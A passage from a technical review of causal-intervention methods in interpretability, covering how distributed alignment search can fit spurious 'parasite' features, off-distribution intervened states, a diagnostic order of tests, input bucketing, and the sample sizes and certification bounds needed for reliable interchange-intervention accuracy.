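In the addition network, a linear map that amplifies can work where a rotation fails. Suppose the size of a is 0.09 to 0.11 instead of 2, while b stays at 0 and its thresholds stay at ±1. A rotation passes on at most half of the difference in a, or about 0.1, which is far too little to reach a threshold. For a linear map, the left side of the condition is 1/0.02 = 50 and the right side is about 1/0.18 = 5.6, so any amplification between 5.6 and 50 works.

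For rotations, Sutter and colleagues prove a stricter version. It requires δ_d > max + δ_s, because a rotation cannot amplify. It also requires the spreads along the two directions to add up to less than twice the gap. The original addition network meets these conditions, but the version with a small a does not. The published proof swaps along the difference of the two directions, which pushes the output the wrong way, but swapping along their sum works under the same conditions.

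Both proofs also assume that the unedited network already gives the algorithm's answers, because a swap within a group leaves the output unchanged. This assumption holds for addition, but not for the rule about gender and verb number that the researchers constructed.

### Gender that controls a verb

Under the constructed rule, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Sutter and colleagues searched the residual stream at the last token of the subject for a variable that would make Pythia-1B follow it when swapped between inputs.

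They compared a rank-1 rotation with a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the hidden state, applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and swaps one of the two. They trained each on 400 pairs and tested it on 50 others. Because several verbs can continue each sentence, they measured the change in log odds between plural and singular verbs instead of IIA.

The slightly more flexible map had strong effects across Pythia's layers, strongest at layer 4. The rotation's effects were weaker and less consistent. The table gives results for two other models at selected layers.

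| Layer | GPT-2 medium, rotation | GPT-2 medium, rotation + linear | Qwen2-1.5B, rotation | Qwen2-1.5B, rotation + linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 2.46 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.89 |
| 11 | 1.56 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 2.83 |
| 14 | 2.31 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 2.55 |
| 18 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.92 | 2.39 |
| 23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 1.70 |

A value of 2.53 means the swap makes the intended verb form about 13 times more likely relative to the other. GPT-2 medium reaches this value with an ordinary rotation of rank 1, so plain DAS is not reliable either. The researchers leave open whether the rotation isolates a parasite feature in this model, but a real rule linking gender to verb number is an implausible alternative.

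In Qwen2, the effect of the more flexible map stays between 1.70 and 2.83 from layer 1 to layer 23, then drops to almost nothing. A real variable at the subject's token would produce a similar curve, with a strong effect until later layers stop reading from that token. The curves are probably similar because the steering direction is real. Verb number can be changed at the subject's token through most of the network, and the parasite feature works at the layers where this is possible. A smooth layer curve can therefore be spurious at every layer, and agreement between neighbouring layers is not independent evidence for the variable.

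Testing on new words does not solve the problem, because both directions can generalise. In another task, Llama-3.1-8B judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Sutter and colleagues trained a swap to make the topic control that judgement, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swaps between topics still made the target judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other one.

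### The carry in Llama

The carry in two-digit addition is a more serious case, because researchers had proposed it as a real variable. Rotations had failed to align it in Llama-3.1-8B, but with the extra linear map, Sutter and colleagues got high accuracy across layers at the last token, peaking at layer 20. Someone who saw only these curves might conclude that the model represents the carry and that plain DAS was slightly too restrictive to find it.

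To test this conclusion, they kept the carry as the variable but changed what it was supposed to do. A swap now had to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9, instead of raising or lowering it by 10. The search at layer 20 succeeded for every number, with accuracy of at least 96.6%. Since no sensible addition algorithm adds 7 when there is a carry, success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry.

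They also moved test prompts to points throughout the two-dimensional space in which the linear map works and recorded how the answer changed. The unedited prompts formed two clusters, one with a carry and one without, and both lay in a region where the answer did not change. The regions that raised or lowered the answer by ten lay along the other diagonal, away from both clusters. The addition network would show the same pattern, with its natural states at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and its steering regions above and below them.

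The map for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B had the same structure. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the model does use the variable, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces verbs of the same number. The position of the unedited prompts is better evidence than the right angle between the two directions, because a linear map can change angles. However, the researchers examined only the best layer for each parasitic task, so the maps do not show whether success at other layers has the same cause.

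The last check was ablation: the researchers deleted the two dimensions and compared the result with deleting random ones.

| Deleted at layer 20 | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The two dimensions found by the search | 98.8% |
| Two random dimensions, average of 10 trials | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

Deleting these dimensions lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, slightly more than deleting random dimensions did. If Llama depended on them for its carry, the deletion should have produced many answers that are wrong by ten. The result is evidence against that dependence, but it is inconclusive because networks can compensate for a deletion and may hold copies of a variable elsewhere. Sutter and colleagues also note that Llama could still represent a carry nonlinearly. The output map and the arbitrary targets do not depend on how the model reacts to a deletion, so they add support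 that the ablation alone cannot give.

### Hidden states that no input produces

In the addition network, the swap creates the state (0, −2), which no input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swaps commonly create such states. For example, if natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper proves that for any convex set of natural states, some coordinate swap produces a state outside the set, unless the set is a box aligned with the swapped coordinates.

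They also measured the effect in practice, using the distance between the natural and edited distributions of hidden states. Boundless DAS on the price task and two other kinds of intervention all produced states farther from the natural distribution than a second natural sample was.

An intervened state that differs from natural ones can be harmless if later layers ignore the differences. It can also activate a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that recognises class A through two hidden units, while a third stays at zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to one class-B state changes the answer to A, as intended, but the two usual units stay at zero and the third produces the whole effect.

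The test may miss this damage because a high IIA reflects only the contexts in the test pairs. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gives the expected answer in some contexts but switches the output to an unrelated class C in others, where no natural input would produce C.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of the alignment. For each swap, they collect natural states in which every variable has the value it should have after the swap, and average them into a target h_target. The penalty is

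½ ‖h_new − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h_target)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two states. Training minimises the usual DAS loss plus this penalty times a chosen weight. In the addition example, the target for a base with a carry and a source without one is (−2, 0). The spurious swap to (0, −2) has a penalty of 4, while swapping along a has the lowest possible penalty, −0.5, but leaves the answer at 91. A strong penalty would therefore make the search fail, as it should.

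On the price task, a small weight on the penalty reduced the distance from natural states without lowering IIA. The researchers also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the subspaces assigned to variables. They used a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes. The distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was 0.997 with the usual loss and 0.999 with the penalty alone. Alignments trained with this penalty transferred better to classes outside their training data.

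The penalty requires natural examples of every combination of values, and Grant and colleagues had to generate extra prompts to get them for the price task. They also warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller. Parasite features are a particular difficulty because the steering direction may be active on other inputs. A swap can then produce a state that occurs naturally in the network, but not on the prompts in question.

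## How to tell the explanations apart

Four explanations predict a low score when searching a single site: the variable is spread over several sites, the network encodes it nonlinearly, it is absent or already used up, or the optimisation failed. Two predict a high score: the site encodes the variable linearly, or the search has fitted an artefact. If the network runs different algorithms on different inputs, the score should fall in between.

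The predictions in the table apply when the alignment map is a rotation, trivial edits fail on the test pairs and the network solves its task. Ablation here means deleting the subspace the search returned. Cells with the same letter in a column have the same prediction, so that column's test alone cannot distinguish their rows.

| Explanation | Rank curve | Site map | Joint intervention | Held-out values | Untrained network | Ablation |
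|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear variable at one site | Rises, then level (a) | Clear band (a) | No gain (a) | Score holds (a) | Low (a) | Errors that fit the loss of the variable |
| Variable spread over sites | Low at every rank (b) | Low at every site (b) | Rises once it includes enough sites | Joint score holds (a) | Low (a) | Little loss at one site (a) |
| Nonlinear variable | Low at every rank (b) | Low at every site (b) | Still low (b) | Low from the start (b) | Low (a) | Little specific loss (a) |
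| Variable absent or already used up | Low at every rank (b) | Low here (b); a band in earlier layers if used up | Still low (b) | Low from the start (b) | Low (a) | Little loss (a) |
| Different algorithms on different inputs | Levels off part-way | Part-way, perhaps at different sites for different inputs | Still part-way | Depends on the values chosen | Low (a) | Errors on some inputs only |
| Fitted artefact | Rises, then level (a) | Clear band (a), or high everywhere | No gain (a) | Falls if memorised, otherwise holds (a) | High if the map does the computing, otherwise low (a) | Little loss (a) |
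| Failed optimisation | Low (b) or jagged | Low (b) or patchy | Still low (b) | Low from the start (b) | Low (a) | Little loss (a) |

The rows for a nonlinear variable, an absent variable and a failed optimisation share a letter in every column, so running the same search at more ranks and sites will rarely tell these explanations apart. Telling them apart takes two other experiments, a whole-state copy and a positive control, and both need little enough compute to run before the sweep.

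### An order of tests

1. Copy the whole state at every site, using pairs that differ in the variable but agree on the algorithm's other variables. This involves no training, so it cannot fail through poor optimisation. If the copy moves the variable, the site carries it in some form, and absence and a spread code drop out for that site. If the copy fails, a learned subspace that succeeds there is suspect. The test is weak near the output.
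2. Where single copies fail, copy several sites together. Success separates a spread variable from an absent one, provided that the set of sites does not already contain the inputs.
3. Run the search on a variable that it ought to find, with the same number of pairs and the same settings. A researcher can train such a variable into a copy of the network. If the search finds it, failed optimisation becomes a less likely reason for low scores elsewhere. The networks without feedback played this part for the onion code.
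4. Sweep the rank at the sites that passed the first test, with several seeds, and report training and held-out scores together. A high training score with a low held-out score means that the search memorised its pairs. If both are low in spite of a working control, a nonlinear code is the main candidate left.
5. If the score is high, try to break it. New values expose a memorised alignment, and an untrained network exposes a map that computes the variable itself. A subspace that joins two unrelated directions can pass both tests, so arbitrary targets, ablation and the position of unedited states have to follow.
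6. If the score levels off part-way, sort the inputs.
7. Try a nonlinear map last, and fix its form in advance. A flexible map tried at the start would succeed under most of the rows and separate nothing.

These tests cannot distinguish some pairs of explanations. A nonlinear code looks the same as a failed search until someone guesses the form of the code, because failed runs, however many, do not prove that no subspace exists. An absent variable also looks the same as one spread over an untested set of sites. Testing larger sets has a limit as a remedy, because the set eventually includes the inputs.

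Ablation can cause little loss whether the subspace holds a linear variable with backup copies or is a fitted artefact. Tests with arbitrary targets can usually distinguish the two, but they cannot rule out two real subspaces whose effects cancel. Two algorithms, each used on a different group of inputs, can also give the same average accuracy as a partly merged variable used on all inputs, as in the middle layers of GPT-2 when it adds three numbers. Sorting the inputs into groups helps tell these apart only if the groups also predict where interventions succeed on new inputs.

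### A search for the carry in written arithmetic

Niall Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) provides a real example of a failure. The study compared versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from successive stages of training. It tested whether the carry into a column has its own subspace while the model is working through an addition. This test used an early version fine-tuned on example answers and the final version, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning. Both write out additions step by step.

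The test pairs were four-digit additions with opposite carries into the tens or hundreds column. The digit before that column was the same in both sums, and the carry out of the column did not change, so the predicted answer differed from the original in exactly one digit. For example, forcing a carry into the tens column of 1324 + 2413 = 3737 should give 3747. An edit that does not change the answer scores zero on these pairs.

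Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs and used 256 others to choose the site and the best of three seeds. The chosen site for both versions was layer 7, immediately before the model computes the target column. The learned windows took up 2,137 of the 4,096 dimensions in the early version and 2,102 in the final one. Scores on the 256 tuning pairs were 3.1% for the early version and 9.4% for the final one, about as poor as the 1.6% and 12.5% on the 64 held-out pairs. The target digit changed in only 1.6% and 14.1% of the held-out cases, so the swap mostly failed to move the carry. In the early version, it also disturbed the other digits, which all stayed the same in only 62.5% of cases.

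In the same study, linear probes for the incoming carry averaged 71% and 74% accuracy across layers at the last token of the prompt, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, they averaged 57% and 61%. The probes could therefore read the carry before the model started writing but could barely read it part-way through, although each probe had at most 192 training problems for 4,096 features. Moving the state along the probe's direction had no more effect than moving it along random directions.

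Dalton also copied whole states at the eight tokens before the target column. At layer 27, which looked best on 16 trial problems, this never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

The most suggestive result comes from blocking the model's attention to parts of the text. Blocking the sentence that applies a carry did little more harm than blocking a random sentence. Also blocking the sentence before it, which usually states the carry, cut the final version's accuracy from 93% to 54%, while blocking a random pair of sentences cut it to 79%. The block also disturbed other digits, so the loss is not specific to the carry. The sample is also small. The study lists 51 problems for this analysis, but all its accuracy figures are multiples of 1/28.

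The intervention failed, which rules out a fitted artefact. The data are also strong evidence against a linear carry at layer 7 that one swap can control. Too low a rank is unlikely to explain the failure, because the subspace covers half the hidden state, far more than a yes-or-no variable should need.

The other explanations remain:

- **Spread over sites.** This fits best. If the carry stands in two earlier sentences, later layers can read it again there, whatever the swap does to one token. The eight copied tokens need not have covered both sentences.
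- **Absent at that site.** With the tested layers eight apart, the search could have missed the carry.
- **Nonlinear.** Testing this requires a whole-state copy at layer 7, and the published copies are for layers 27 and 28.
- **Different algorithms.** The final version's eight successes may have something in common. The study did not sort them.
- **Failed optimisation.** A subspace of 2,137 dimensions in 4,096 has about 4.2 million free parameters, and the search had 1,024 pairs. A training score would show whether it memorised them or never converged, which can happen late. Windows so close to half the state would also fit a search that started at half and hardly moved.

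Dalton draws a similar conclusion and lists five possible causes: distributed computation, nonlinear features, the choice of sites, the optimisation and the assumed carry itself. The next step that takes the least work would be to copy the whole state over both sentences, at every layer.

### Sorting the inputs when a score levels off part-way

An IIA of 0.78 can mean that swaps fail at random, or that they always work between some inputs and often fail between others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026), researchers at Stanford University and the company Goodfire separate the two cases with a graph in which each input is a point. They swap the variable between every pair of inputs in both directions and connect the two points if both swaps give the predicted output. For 512 inputs, this takes 261,632 swaps.

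A greedy search then looks for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of possible connections exist. The researchers train a classifier to predict an input's bucket so they can check the sorting on new inputs.

The first example is a GPT-2 small model trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. A search for a one-dimensional subspace encoding the final answer reached an accuracy of about 0.78 at an early site. The inputs were then sorted into two groups, according to whether "A and B" was true or false. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between groups.

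Accuracy plateaus because the site holds only C, and a short calculation gives nearly the observed value. If each comparison is true half the time, "A and B" is true for a quarter of the inputs, and base and source agree on it in 10 of 16 pairs. Copying C gives the right answer in all of those pairs, but in the other 6 only when the source's C is true, which is half the time. The expected accuracy is therefore 13/16, or 0.81. The researchers then searched for "A and B" as a separate variable, found it at another site with almost perfect accuracy, and split it into A and B in the same way.

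The cause is less clear-cut in the second example. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered who had filled a particular container. The hypothesised variable was the position in the list of the statement containing the answer. Copying the whole state at the last token in layer 15 worked in both directions for only 24% of input pairs.

The successes came mostly from questions about the first three statements and the last one. Keeping only questions about those four positions raised IIA to 90%. Selecting questions with a classifier that uses the model's internal features raised it to 98%. With four equally common positions, an edit that does nothing would be right about a quarter of the time, so these scores are evidence that the model uses position for some inputs.

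The third example needs more caution. A subspace for the language of a city, trained on RAVEL prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. Sorting produced a bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But cities within each bucket share a language, so doing nothing would score 100%. The high scores therefore show only that the swap is harmless within a language, not that it transfers the language. The researchers likewise conclude that the subspace fails across languages. Anyone who uses the method should recompute the do-nothing baseline for each bucket.

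Small buckets may also be due to chance, because the search selects groups of inputs whose swaps succeed. If swaps succeeded at random for half of all pairs of 512 inputs, the graph would still contain a fully connected group of about 13 inputs.

A high score does not guarantee a single algorithm either. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that reproduce a behaviour when the rest is disabled. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition but less than 0% on a task like the one with the containers. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks recovered 92% on addition and 70% on the other task. It combined components from the two tasks' separate circuits, which could not be inferred from its scores.

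Rai and colleagues also compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. A wide DAS subspace can similarly contain two mechanisms, so sorting can be worthwhile even when the average is high.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

Suppose the true IIA is 0.80 at rank 4 and 0.85 at rank 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs

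n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

test pairs at each rank, which comes to about 900. A gap between 0.75 and 0.85 needs about 250, and one between 0.83 and 0.85 about 5,300. Many of the small bumps on published rank curves are below what their test sets can resolve.

Comparing the ranks takes fewer pairs if both are scored on the same ones, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the comparison. If 3% of pairs succeed only at rank 4 and 8% only at rank 8, about 340 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

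These figures assume independent pairs. A few dozen prompts yield thousands of pairs, but each prompt appears in many of them, so its peculiarities affect all of those pairs. A bootstrap should therefore resample prompts, not pairs.

In the carry study, 64 pairs give 95% intervals of roughly 0.3 to 8% for the early version and 6.5 to 23% for the final one. These intervals are narrow enough to conclude that both searches failed. The difference between the versions is weak evidence that the final one has a more usable carry (p ≈ 0.03 in an exact test).

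### The best of many searches

Choosing the maximum score inflates the estimate further. If all 24 combinations of four ranks and six sites have a true IIA of 0.80, and each is tested on its own 200 pairs, each score has a standard error of 0.028 and the highest will average about 0.855. With three equally good seeds for each setting, there are 72 scores and the highest averages about 0.87. A paper that reported this maximum would show a peak even though the true IIA is the same at every setting. Testing every setting on the same pairs makes the errors move together, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

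The simplest remedy, used in the carry study, is to choose the site and seed on one set of pairs and report the score on another. In the example, the winner's score would fall back to about 0.80 on fresh pairs.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend repeating the whole discovery process on resampled data. For circuits, they suggest requiring at least 100 resamples and an average overlap above 0.8 before calling the result stable. They also want researchers to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. A comparable measure of overlap for two DAS subspaces of rank k is trace(P₁P₂)/k, which is 1 for identical subspaces and k/d on average for random ones. Random subspaces as wide as those in the carry study would overlap by about half.

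Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses researchers who watch the score as it comes in. For a test set of fixed size, a standard bound guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating accuracy to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 pairs. The bound also covers the best of K candidates if δ is replaced with δ/K, which raises the number of pairs to about 1,600 for the 72 searches above. The bound assumes that the number of pairs is fixed in advance, so it doesn't hold if someone checks the accuracy after every hundred pairs and stops when they like the result.

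Asiaee uses confidence sequences for that, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. The simple version has a wider margin than a test with a fixed sample size: 0.095 compared with 0.043 after 1,000 pairs.

A better version checks each candidate value m of the true score with a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets that m is wrong. Each test result B multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is a stake chosen beforehand. If m is the true value, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the interval excludes every m for which the capital reaches 20.

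The intervals narrow quickly when the results vary little. A reduced version of a network that recognizes handwritten digits had a fidelity of about 0.99. Certifying that its fidelity was at least 0.90 took 64 tests with the betting method and 1,141 with the simple sequence.

The method also lets a researcher search for failures without invalidating the reported score. The researcher can draw a share α of the tests from wherever failures seem likely, as long as the rest follow the original distribution and each result is weighted to correct for the bias. With α = 0.3, no weight exceeds 1.43. This did not save time in Asiaee's experiments, where certifying a borderline score took a median of 3,800 tests when past failures guided the sampling and 1,217 with plain random sampling.

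These guarantees apply only to the stated population of inputs and swaps. The reduced digit network that scored 0.99 when each test swapped a unit with probability 0.1 scored 0.69 when that probability was 0.5. The interval measures how often the swap works, not why it works, so a fitted artefact can also have a narrow interval close to 1.
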